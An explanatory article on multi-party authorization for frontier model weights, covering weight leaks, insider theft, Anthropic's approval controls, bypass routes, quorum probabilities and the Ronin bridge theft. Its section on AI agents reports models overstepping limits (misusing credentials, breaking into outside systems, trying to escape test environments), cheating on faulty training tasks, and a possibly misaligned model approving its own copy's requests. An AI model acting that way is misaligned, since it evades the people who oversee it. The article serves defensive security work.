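# Multi-party authorization for copying, moving, deleting and releasing frontier model weights

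## What is being protected, and why one person's permission is not enough

Multi-party authorization is a security rule that lets a computer system carry out a sensitive action only after a set number of authorized people have agreed to it. The idea is older than computers, and *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a review for the US weapons laboratory Sandia, found versions of it in banking, casinos, aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear weapons work. AI companies have begun to apply it to the files that hold their most capable models. In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed two-party authorization for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls.

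### What weights are and where copies lie

A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Like any large language model, it turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and turns the result back into text. Most of the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training runs a vast amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to improve the model's predictions. The developer then saves the weights as files, which hold what the model has learned.

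The files are large. Meta's 2023 LLaMA models had between 7 billion and 65 billion weights, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an account of how they leaked. Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so the largest takes up about 130 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights would fill two terabytes, and in a study of how to secure weights, the US research organisation RAND (2024) puts frontier models in the terabytes. That is a lot to send across a network unnoticed, but a two-terabyte drive fits in a shirt pocket. A thief can also shrink the files by rounding each weight to fewer bits (quantisation), though this makes the model somewhat worse.

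Model weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost but still needs computers to run the model on and knowledge of its architecture, the arrangement of layers into which the weights fit. RAND notes that a thief might work out the architecture from the stolen files.

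A developer rarely keeps only one copy of a model's weights. The training cluster periodically saves a full snapshot so that a crash does not lose the whole run. Once the model is in service, every group of machines that answers users' requests needs the weights in memory, and a developer that sells through several cloud companies has such machines at each of them. Researchers load the weights on other machines to test and modify the model. Backups are kept elsewhere, preferably out of reach of whatever might destroy the originals. Each additional copy makes losing the model less likely but gives a thief another place to steal it from.

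### Four acts and whether anyone can undo them

A developer may want approval for four things that people and programs do to weights: copying, moving, deleting and releasing them.

Exporting model weights means copying them outside the developer's own systems. The original stays in place, so the developer may not learn of a theft by looking at its files. The new holder can run the model without the filters and monitoring the developer uses on its own service. Nobody can reverse the theft. The developer can fix the security flaw and take the thief to court, but it cannot delete a copy on someone else's disk, and any safeguard it adds later protects only the copies it still controls.

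Moving weights, for instance from one cloud to another, means copying them and then deleting the original, so it carries the risks of both. If the files land in a storage area with looser permissions, the developer can move them back, but that repairs the mistake only if nobody read them in the meantime. If the original is deleted before anyone has checked the new copy, and the new copy turns out to be damaged, the developer may have no intact copy left.

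Deleting one of many copies of the weights causes an interruption while the machines load another. If the last copy is deleted, the developer has to pay to train the model again. RAND estimates that training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU-year is one AI chip running for a year), and a repeated run would not produce exactly the same model. A backup makes deletion reversible, as long as the person who deleted the original cannot also delete the backup.

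Releasing means publishing the weights for anyone to download. Some developers do this as a policy, but one employee could also do it by mistake or out of spite by changing the settings on a storage folder. A release is at least as final as a theft, because any number of people can then hold the model. RAND's study excludes published models because guarding particular copies of a model has no value once anyone can get it.

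### Where ordinary access control stops

The usual defence is access control, which a US government *National Information Assurance (IA) Glossary* describes as the process of granting or denying specific requests. A person first proves who they are, for example with a password and a hardware token. An administrator has given that person a role, such as training engineer, with a list of permissions. Under the principle of least privilege, the list contains only what the work requires. This keeps out strangers and most colleagues, but it does not prevent misuse by someone whose work requires access, because the system checks whether a request comes from a permitted account and cannot check the reason for it. In security terms, such a person becomes an insider when they misuse their legitimate access, whether willingly or under pressure. The system also treats an intruder who has stolen an engineer's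 login as if they were the engineer.

One of the best-known leaks of weights happened after the developer had given complete files to people outside the company. In February 2023 Meta made LLaMA available to researchers whom it approved case by case, as CyberScoop reported. The following month somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and copies spread by BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. In June senators on the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) asked Meta how it had assessed the risk of the release, and how it was changing its policies given the model's "unrestrained availability". Each approved researcher had received the whole model, so its secrecy depended on the least careful of them. A second approver inside Meta could have helped only when the company was deciding whether to give out the files.

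Mistral, a French developer, lost control of a model in much the same way in January 2024. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The leaked copy was a quantised version of an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2. Even so, The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that it equalled or beat Mistral's best openly released model in most early user tests, and that only GPT-4 beat it on one benchmark. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer recognise its own model, but this did not let Mistral get the model back. RAND cites both leaks in counting at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time escaped irreversibly.

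The clearest public record of insider theft at a large AI developer is the case of Linwei Ding, who took documents rather than weights. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, the evidence at trial was that Ding uploaded more than two thousand confidential pages from Google's network to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. During those months Ding was discussing a senior post at one Chinese technology company and then founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer.

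A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, but the theft counts stood. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the judge found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that the conduct would. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one year in prison less a day, two years of supervised release, and restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities with ties to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade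 secret theft*).

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet it went on for about eleven months. A rule requiring a second approver would not have suited the material Ding took, because engineers read internal documents all day and nobody could approve each one. The rule is easier to apply to weights. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require unrestricted access to the full weights, because software can pass questions to the model and return the answers without exposing the files. Few people need to copy a whole model, so having a colleague approve each copy adds comparatively little work.

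Requiring more than one person's permission slows work, which matters to companies in a race. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The charge is unproven. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story, reports that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit Alfozan for a new AI venture. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to the company's code could see the details of sensitive projects they didn't work on. OpenAI responded that its shared code store does not contain model weights, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate stores with strict controls. Will DePue, a researcher who left the company in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice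 velocity for security".

### What a second person adds

Under multi-party authorization, no single account can authorize an action. A requester, who may be a person or a program, asks for an action. An approver, who must be a different person, consents or refuses. The system acts only when it has the required number of consents, which may be two or more. When the number is two, this is called two-party control or dual authorization.

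Multi-party authorization works like a company cheque that needs two signatures. Either signatory can write the cheque, but the bank should pay only when both have signed. A dishonest treasurer then needs a colleague who will join in, can be deceived, or signs without reading. Someone who forges the treasurer's signature must also forge the second one.

Pedersen separates engineered controls, such as a safe with two locks, from human ones, which work only as long as people follow the procedure. A staff handbook rule that two engineers must agree before anyone copies a model is a human control. An engineer whose account can still run the copy command can ignore the rule.

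Two-person integrity is a stricter rule. No one is ever alone with the protected thing, and each person present must be able to recognise a wrong act by the other, as when two employees open a safe together and count the cash in each other's sight. The US Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* gives a similar definition, under which no lone individual has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive or other crucial asset. Terms are used inconsistently, which can mislead anyone comparing security policies. The US standards agency NIST, for example, defines *dual authorization* as requiring the "presence and actions" of two authorized people, each capable of detecting an incorrect procedure. A manager who taps "approve" on a phone without understanding the command has given a second signature but has not met that definition.

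With model weights, there is a wide gap between approving access and controlling how it is used. A second person's approval may open a working session on a machine that holds the model. If the requester then works there unobserved for an hour, the second person has controlled access to the machine but not what the requester did on it.

Separation of duties splits a process into steps and gives them to different people, so that the clerk who enters a supplier's bill in the accounts does not also sign the cheque. Each does one part without approving the other's, and fraud would require both parts. Multi-party authorization depends on this separation particularly for its list of approvers. An engineer who can both request a copy of the weights and edit that list could add a friend or a second account of their own, and one person's permission would again be enough.

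## From request to action: how an approval works

Anthropic has publicly described its approval system several times since 2023. *Frontier Model Security* (2023), a blog post from July, set out the basic rule that no one has permanent access to critical production systems. Anyone who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason, and gets it for a limited time. Anthropic wanted this rule for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models, and thought even young AI companies without large resources could apply it.

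By May 2025 Anthropic had automated its rule for model weights. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key and explain why they need it, and a second party must agree "at the time of the request". The permission expires automatically. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is a tier on Anthropic's scale, which is separate from RAND's security levels. It is meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make weapons such as biological or chemical ones.

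### The steps of one approval

Suppose an engineer has to copy a newly trained model from the training cluster to the storage area that supplies the machines answering customers.

The engineer first files a request, explaining what they want to do and why. Without a reason, the approver can judge only whether they recognise the engineer's name. The reason can also help a later investigation. If the engineer wrote that they were investigating a crash, and no machine crashed that day, the investigator can start from that false statement.

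The system then has to establish that the request really comes from the engineer. A password is weak evidence because a fake login page can collect it. A security key signs a challenge from the website together with the site's address, so the real site will reject a signature made for a fake one. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says it uses hardware keys because they resist fake login pages. It also lets only approved, company-managed devices log in to systems that contain weights. An intruder may instead wait until the engineer has logged in and steal the token that keeps the session open. To prevent the use of stolen tokens elsewhere, Anthropic's systems refuse operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations. The approver needs an equally strong login. If approvers can consent by replying to an email, anyone who has broken into their mailbox can consent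 too.

Next, the system sends the request to someone eligible to approve it. It must exclude the requester, including any second account they own, and should choose people who understand the work. If requesters can pick any colleague, a dishonest requester will pick whoever asks the fewest questions. If the pool of approvers is too small, requests made at three in the morning go unanswered, and engineers start looking for a way to work without approval.

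The approver consents or refuses. Anthropic's phrase "at the time of the request" rules out consent given in advance, such as a form signed in January that lets an engineer use the weights all year. A designer also has to decide what happens when nobody answers. If a request is approved automatically after an hour without a reply, an attacker can send it at night, when the approvers are likely to be asleep.

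After the approvers consent, the safer way to grant access is to issue the engineer a short-lived token, a piece of signed data that the storage system accepts as proof of permission. Adding the engineer to the group that can read the weights would be simpler, but somebody would have to remember to remove them afterward. If nobody did, most of the team would have standing access after a year. In an October 2024 plan kept on its safety policy web page, Anthropic (2026) said that access would be temporary and limited to the permissions the work needs.

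The storage system must check the token before it copies anything. Sometimes developers put the check only in the web page or command-line tool where people file requests. An engineer can then skip that tool and send the copy command straight to the storage system, which will run it.

The token stops working when its time is up, so someone who steals it can use it only for the minutes that are left. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Short limits are harder to apply to large files, because a two-terabyte model takes nearly four and a half hours to copy at one gigabit per second. If the system checks the token only when the copy begins, a one-hour permission allows several hours of copying, but if it checks throughout, the token has to last as long as the transfer. Expiry also doesn't affect files the engineer has already copied.

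Finally, the system logs the request, the reason, both identities, the decision and the operation that ran. Neither the requester nor the approver should be able to edit this log. Security staff can use it to spot colleagues who always approve each other's requests, and can compare it with the storage system's own record of copies. A copy with no matching approval means that someone has bypassed the approval system. Anthropic expected its system to help with detection in this way, since there is less access to monitor when very few people have it.

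### Whom the control is meant to stop

The ASL-3 security standard is meant to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covers hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, and roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop new attacks from unknown software flaws.

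A footnote limits Anthropic's promise of robust controls against employees to "basic insider risk", meaning insiders who have no standing or temporary access to the systems that process weights. "Sophisticated insider risk" comes from people who have standing access to those systems or can request temporary access. These insiders are out of scope, as are all insiders working for a state.

So "sophisticated" refers to a person's access, not their skill. Anyone who can file a request in the two-party system is a sophisticated insider by this definition, and Anthropic therefore does not promise that the system will stop the people who use it.

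Multi-party authorization is useful against someone who has stolen a user's account. Anthropic says its purpose is to lower the chance that one compromised account exposes the weights. An intruder on an engineer's laptop needs a colleague's approval, and the colleague may call the engineer to check. The control also blocks employees whose work doesn't involve the weights from widening their own access. A dishonest engineer with a legitimate role has to write a plausible reason and get a colleague to accept it. This may deter some, but colleagues will usually believe a plausible reason.

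Anthropic drew this line in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, shortly before the company activated ASL-3 that month. Earlier versions of the policy, its public framework for catastrophic risks, had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The amendment, which Anthropic calls a minor revision on its policy page, removed from the standard an ordinary engineer with access who decides, without any state's help, to steal the weights. In announcing ASL-3, Anthropic did list protection against more sophisticated insiders among the things it would keep improving.

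Employees of cloud providers would also not need to file a request with Anthropic if they could reach the machines directly. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argued that the standard's promise about corporate espionage teams covers such teams at the companies that host Anthropic's models. In May 2025, Anthropic said its partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and approval of access for model deployments.

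The approval rule seems to have changed little since then, although Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 after finding its lists of required controls "overly rigid". The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has been in force since 8 July and commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. These include "a number of noteworthy security controls", which the commitment does not name, and the specifics may change. The February Risk Report does specify that a second employee must approve requests for access to model weights and other sensitive resources, but Anthropic withheld part of the description for public safety. Anthropic still put sophisticated insiders out of scope because defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

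Version 3.4 also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which apply once AI can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Under them, even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should not gain much ability to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on every employee and contractor, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

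### Approving a person or approving an act

The approvals Anthropic has publicly described give an employee access to a system for a limited time. Approving a single action is stricter. The difference is easiest to see when the same request, the engineer's copy of the new model, goes through both kinds of approval.

| | Approving a session | Approving one action |
|---|---|---|
| What the approver agrees to | The engineer may use the weight storage for an hour | The system may copy this model to this address, once, before 14:00 |
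| What the engineer can do next | Anything the role allows, such as reading other models | Only the named copy |
| What an intruder on the engineer's laptop can do | Whatever the engineer can do | Start the named copy to its proper destination |
| What the log records | An approved session, and any commands the machine recorded | The exact operation and who agreed to it |

For the stricter kind of approval to work, the approval has to be bound to the operation. That means the approver's consent covers a fixed set of details, and the system will not act if any detail differs. For the engineer's copy, the details would be:

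- the operation, here "copy", so that nobody can use the approval to move or delete the files;
- the hash of the model's files;
- the exact destination;
- the time at which the approval expires;
- a number that the system will accept only once.

A hash is a short string that a standard calculation produces from a file of any size. Changing a single bit gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A file name identifies only a place in storage, so if the approval said "the file called test-model", someone could put the company's best model under that name after the approver had consented. Large models fill many files, so the developer can hash each one and then hash the list of hashes to get a single string that identifies the whole model.

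The approver's device signs these details with a key that never leaves the device. The storage system verifies the signature and checks that the signer is eligible and is not the requester. It compares the hash, operation and destination with what it is about to do. Then it checks the time, marks the one-time number as used, and makes the copy.

The system that performs the copy should make these checks itself. If it only checks with a separate service that the engineer has an approval, the engineer can get approval to copy a harmless test model and use it to copy a different one. The one-time number prevents someone from reusing a genuine approval from last week. The approver also has to see the same details that the device signs, because attackers have succeeded by showing approvers something else.

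Approving single actions is practical when the actions are few and people can describe them beforehand, as with copying a finished model to a new cluster. A researcher investigating why a model gives strange answers cannot list every command in advance, and a colleague who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them. This work needs approval for a whole session, so the developer has to limit what the researcher can do in it. The researcher could work on a machine that has the model but cannot send files out, with a second person watching or every command recorded.

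A cap on outgoing data also helps. If a machine can send out no more than ten megabytes a second, an hour's session can remove at most 36 gigabytes, less than two per cent of a two-terabyte model. Anthropic introduced such limits along with two-party control, and in May 2025 called them preliminary.

### Ways round the approval

Anyone who can change the approval system's configuration alone can bypass it. An administrator could switch off the approval requirement, copy the weights, and switch it on again a few minutes later. A second person must therefore approve any change to the system itself, including the list of approvers, the operations that need approval, how long permissions last, the code that enforces them, and the log settings.

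The same goes for the system that manages employees' accounts. An administrator who can create an account, or register a new security key for an existing one, can create a fake second party or take over a real one. Some account always has the highest level of access, such as the one that owns the company's cloud subscription. The developer can require several people to use that account's credentials, for instance by dividing a key among them.

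Companies have long required more than one party to approve changes to written policies. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. This process does not establish who can edit the software that enforces the two-party rule, which would need a similar arrangement.

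Programs also load and save the weights, often outside working hours. They do this through service accounts, which are identities for programs, and no person approves each use. Anyone who can log in as a service account gets its access. Developers can block people from logging in to the account and limit it to one operation, such as loading a particular model into the memory of particular machines.

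Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reported that the company had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data, but gave no figures. The company had also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so a program that can read the weights cannot necessarily send them anywhere.

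People who can change a program's code can use the program's permissions. An engineer might add a few lines to the software that loads the model, so that it also writes a copy elsewhere. The software already has permission to read the files, so the approval system would detect nothing unusual. This is why Anthropic's October 2024 plan paired multi-party authorization with mandatory review of production code, and why RAND's security levels include a rule on code changes.

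In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it required extra reviews for some changes, made particular teams responsible for critical files, and required a cryptographic signature on every change. It also verifies signatures when it turns source code into running programs, which makes it harder to run code that differs from the reviewed version.

The approval service may fail during an outage that keeps customers from reaching the model. If engineers have no official way to act, they will create an unofficial one and probably leave it in place. Many organisations therefore keep an emergency route, called break-glass access after the glass over a fire alarm. It lets a few on-call staff act without the usual approval, but it immediately alerts people outside their team and expires quickly. After each use, somebody reviews what happened and the organisation replaces the emergency credentials.

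An attacker might cause an outage to get the emergency route opened, so the developer should decide beforehand which operations it allows. Restarting machines and reloading a model from an approved copy are reasonable repairs. The route should exclude publishing the weights and deleting the backups, since neither ever fixes an outage. Copying weights to new machines is harder to rule out, because the model may have to run elsewhere if a cloud region fails. The developer can approve a short list of backup destinations in normal times and limit emergency copying to those.

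Approval systems also accumulate exceptions. A team may have an old tool that cannot request approval, and the security staff may exempt it until someone rewrites it. In May 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as continuing work, along with better measurement of whether staff resolved them on time. It did not say which controls had exceptions, so outsiders cannot tell how many exceptions involved weights.

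### AI agents as requesters and reviewers

An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results. Agents now do much of the engineering at Anthropic. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in August that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases. Agents will need to copy weights or change the systems that protect them, so the approval rule has to specify what an agent counts as.

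An agent that makes requests should have its own identity. If it works through the engineer's account, the log will show the engineer as the requester, and nobody can tell later which of them did what. The agent also should not inherit all of the engineer's permissions. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 very rarely took somewhat security-sensitive actions, such as trying to overwrite the main version of shared code or using login credentials in ways the user had not intended. An approval for one named copy lets such an agent do much less than an open session does.

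Someone other than the engineer who started the agent should approve its request to act on weights. The engineer can catch an agent that has misunderstood the task or is acting badly, but the approval must also protect against a dishonest engineer or a stolen account. In those cases the engineer and the agent count as one party, because the agent's instructions came from the engineer's account.

The evidence on how well people check agents is discouraging. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually asks the user before running a command that the user has not already allowed. Anthropic judged this review to be weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. Nearly all the commands are harmless, so users become less careful. Most users also let the agent change code and run simple commands without asking. The company's next Risk Report, in August 2026, described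 an incident that *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists as "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources".

In May 2025 Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files, and to speed up re-review when approved changes received small updates. In February 2026 it reported that people review code before it enters shared codebases, and that a Claude model also checks it for common errors, obvious security flaws, and differences between what a change is supposed to do and what it does. In these accounts the model works alongside a human reviewer, and it is less clear whether Claude could replace one.

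Using a model to review requests has some advantages. A model reads the thousandth request as closely as the first, and can compare a request with far more records than a colleague would look up. In what Anthropic called an early pilot evaluation, a model that supervises the actions of its coding agents caught 91 per cent of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks, and between 98 and 100 per cent of the examples in three smaller sets.

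In daily use, the supervisor ran on at least a tenth of code edits and commands for most employees and flagged about 10,000 cases a week. Other models filtered and summarised these cases, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 transcripts. A reviewer that misses nine attacks in a hundred also gives poor protection if the attacker can keep trying. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 61 per cent. The first refusal should therefore bring in a person.

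A second party is useful because whatever corrupts or deceives the requester is unlikely to affect the approver in the same way. An AI reviewer lacks this independence when the same model wrote the request. Two running copies of Claude have the same weights and so the same blind spots, and if training has left the model with a harmful aim, both copies have it. A model from another company would be less similar, although it may have learned from much of the same text.

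The reviewing model also fails as a second party if the requester can edit its instructions, since the requester is then approving their own request. Even a requester who can't edit them could write a sentence in the justification field telling the model to approve.

An AI reviewer can reasonably count as the second party if a different model or a person wrote the request, the requester has no control over the reviewer, the developer has tested the reviewer against people trying to fool it, and the action is easy to undo. Restarting a service or making a small correction to already approved code would qualify. Exporting weights, deleting the last backup, publishing a model and changing the approval rules would not, so the second party for these should be a person.

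Even there, a model can have the power to refuse, because a mistaken refusal causes some delay, while a mistaken approval may lead to the loss of the weights. Anthropic built something like this for its test environments after its models broke into outside systems during security tests. When a classifier detects a model trying to escape, the system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

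The person who receives an alert can still dismiss it. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic used automated monitors to look for faulty training tasks that a model could pass by cheating. It found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left the faulty tasks in use for longer, and it is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. For weights, a developer could require two people to overrule a refusal.

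## How many approvers, and how a key is divided among them

Two-party control is the smallest case of a quorum rule, under which an action needs approval from k of n eligible people. A company might require three of five, written 3-of-5. If the requester's consent counts as one of the k, two-party control in a team of five is 2-of-5.

If k, the number of approvers required out of n, is too low, an attacker with a few stolen accounts can copy the weights. If k is too high, the developer's own staff cannot act when somebody is on holiday or asleep.

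### Two ways a quorum can fail

Suppose each of five approvers independently has a 2 per cent chance of being under an attacker's control, perhaps because the attacker has stolen their login. The 2 per cent is invented, because good measurements do not exist. Eyal (2021), in *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design*, studied how owners of digital money should divide control among several keys, and called studies of how often people lose or leak keys "critically missing".

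The chance that the attacker controls two particular approvers and not the other three is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.038 per cent. Five people make ten possible pairs, so the chance that the attacker controls exactly two is ten times that, 0.376 per cent. Adding the much smaller chances of three, four and five gives 0.384 per cent. The general formula is:

P(at least k of n) = the sum, for every i from k to n, of [n! / (i! × (n − i)!)] × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

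Here n is the size of the pool, k is the number of approvals required, p is the chance that the attacker controls any one approver, and i is the exact number of approvers the attacker controls. The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every whole number below it, down to 1, so 5! is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 120. The part in square brackets is the number of different groups of i people in the pool. For example, a pool of five has ten different pairs.

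Engineers use the same sum for redundant equipment. Adams, in *Binomial Distribution And The “k-out-of-n” Case*, a NASA note, applies it to a spacecraft that needs two of its four gyroscopes. It also gives the chance that a quorum can act at all, if p becomes the chance that an approver is able to answer. With 90 per cent for each approver, again an invented number, a pool of five has these odds:

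| Rule | Attacker controls enough approvers | Enough approvers can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 9.6% | 99.999% |
| 2-of-5 | 0.38% | 99.95% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.008% | 99.1% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.00008% | 91.9% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.0000003% | 59% |

With five approvers, requiring three approvals instead of two makes an attacker about 50 times less likely to succeed, and fewer than 1% of requests then have to wait. Requiring all five approvals would delay 40% of requests.

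Adding approvers without raising the number of approvals required makes the rule weaker. An attacker controls at least 2 of 20 approvers about 6 per cent of the time, some 16 times as often as at least 2 of 5, because 20 people make 190 pairs and 5 people make 10. RAND also uses 20 as a ceiling on how many people can copy weights. Companies tend to enlarge the pool gradually, since adding one more approver is an easy answer to complaints about delay. A pool of 20 would need five approvals for each request to be at least as safe as 3-of-5.

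These odds apply to an outsider who starts with no approvals. A dishonest engineer in the pool already has one. Under 2-of-5, this engineer needs one of the other four, and the chance that the same attacker controls at least one of them is 7.8 per cent. Under 3-of-5, the engineer needs two of the other four, and the chance falls to 0.23 per cent. A developer that worries about insiders as well as stolen accounts therefore gains a lot from requiring a third approval.

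In Eyal's model, a key can be lost, so that nobody has it, leaked, so that both the owner and the attacker have it, or stolen, so that only the attacker has it. Similarly, an approver's account can be lost when the approver leaves the company, leaked when an intruder copies their login, or stolen when an intruder takes over the account and locks them out. Theft is the worst of these because it gives the attacker an approval and takes one away from the developer.

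Eyal found that, with three keys, 2-of-3 was the best rule over a wide range of settings. If each key has a 5 per cent chance of being lost and a 5 per cent chance of being leaked, a single key fails 10 per cent of the time and 2-of-3 fails 1.45 per cent of the time. With four keys and no takeovers, requiring any two is generally better when loss is more likely than leakage, and requiring any three is generally better when leakage is more likely.

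Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, looked for the ratio of k to n that minimizes the total expected loss from theft and lockout. They found that better protection for each key justifies a higher threshold, because in their model it makes each additional signature a bigger obstacle to the thief without changing the owner's risk of lockout.

They acknowledge that their model simplifies by treating 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as equivalent. With the invented numbers above, the attacker beats 2-of-3 about 0.12 per cent of the time and 4-of-6 about 500 times less often. A 4-of-6 group is also slightly more likely to be able to act (98.4 against 97.2 per cent). If approvers fail independently, raising the threshold and the number of approvers together improves both security and availability, but takes more people's time.

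Both studies count a lockout as a total loss, because money that nobody can sign for is gone. With model weights, the harm from a lockout depends on what the approvers control. If they approve requests to copy a model, a missing approver causes a delay, so the developer can set a high k. If they hold parts of the only key to an encrypted backup, missing holders can make the backup permanently unreadable, so the developer should choose n well above k. Ray and Saraswathi also found that the threshold should generally fall over time where owners gradually lose track of their keys. A developer could apply this to a backup key by requiring 4 of 7 parts at first and 3 of 7 after a long, publicly announced wait.

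### When approvers fall together

The formula is valid only if approvers fail independently. Adams states this condition and adds that the formula does not cover common-cause failure, in which one event disables several parts at once. In one example from the NASA note, a rescue mission needs six of eight helicopters. If each works 80 per cent of the time, the mission has enough 79.7 per cent of the time, but a sandstorm could ground all eight.

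The equivalent for approvers is common-cause compromise. An attacker who breaks into the company's login system can act as all five approvers without deceiving any of them. Safety engineers often account for shared failures by assuming that a fixed share of each part's failures comes from a common cause. If that share is a twentieth, an approver's 2 per cent risk of compromise includes a 0.1 per cent chance that all the approvers are compromised at once.

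Under 3-of-5, that small chance raises the attacker's odds from 0.008 per cent to about 0.11 per cent, a roughly 14-fold increase. Requiring a fourth approval would lower the figure only to 0.10 per cent, and a fifth would hardly change it. Past a certain point, a developer gains more by making its approvers less alike than by adding more of them. Shared causes also affect availability, since none of the five can approve anything while the login system is down.

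The theft from the Ronin bridge in March 2022 showed how much one company's control of several keys can weaken a large quorum. The bridge moved digital money in and out of the network behind Axie Infinity, an online game made by Sky Mavis. Nine computers, called validators, each held a signing key, and Ronin's *Community Alert* states that a withdrawal needed five of the nine signatures. If each key had had an independent 2 per cent chance of being compromised, an attacker would have had less than a one in two million chance of getting five.

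Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the company's account of the theft, attackers deceived one employee with a targeted message, used that person's access to enter the company's systems, and reached all four keys. They still needed one more signature.

The attackers got the fifth signature from the Axie DAO, a separate organisation that ran another validator. In November 2021 the DAO had allowed Sky Mavis, which was struggling with a surge in users, to sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, and the attackers used it from inside Sky Mavis to obtain the DAO's signature. On 23 March they took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar, in two transactions.

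Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large outflows and discovered the theft six days later, when a user could not make a withdrawal. The FBI attributed the attack to the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea. The rule appeared to require five independent signatures, but in practice an attacker needed only to get into one company.

According to Fortune (2022), Sky Mavis said it would raise the requirement to eight of nine. That would have stopped the attackers, who had only five signatures, but it makes the bridge depend on nearly every validator. If each validator were available 90 per cent of the time, as assumed for the approvers above, at least eight would be available only 77 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent for at least five. The company also planned to increase the number of validators from nine to 21 within three months, and eventually to more than a hundred.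 More validators help if different organisations run them and the number of required signatures rises too.

In a book on building secure systems, Google engineers describe a similar weakness in ordinary approval systems. In a large company, the people involved in an approval usually work on the same kind of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who can break into one can probably break into others. Giving people a second, more secure computer for sensitive work helps, but Google found this expensive and hard to keep up once management's attention moved elsewhere.

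Google's alternative for very risky operations is to send the request to a locked-down phone, where the person who made it must confirm it. The service will not act without a signed message that they did. This stops an attacker who controls many office computers, but not a dishonest employee, who can confirm their own request, so Google recommends also requiring approval by a second person.

Approvers should therefore differ in the things that one event could take away from all of them:

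- Their manager. Google's engineers warn that people find it hard to refuse a request from a superior, and two approvers with the same boss are open to the same pressure.
- Their device. A flaw in one operating system, or in the software that manages company laptops, should not give an attacker the whole quorum.
- Their login system. Otherwise an administrator who can register new security keys holds the whole quorum.
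- Their place. A fire, a power cut or an intruder in one office should not affect every approver, and a colleague in another time zone can answer at night.

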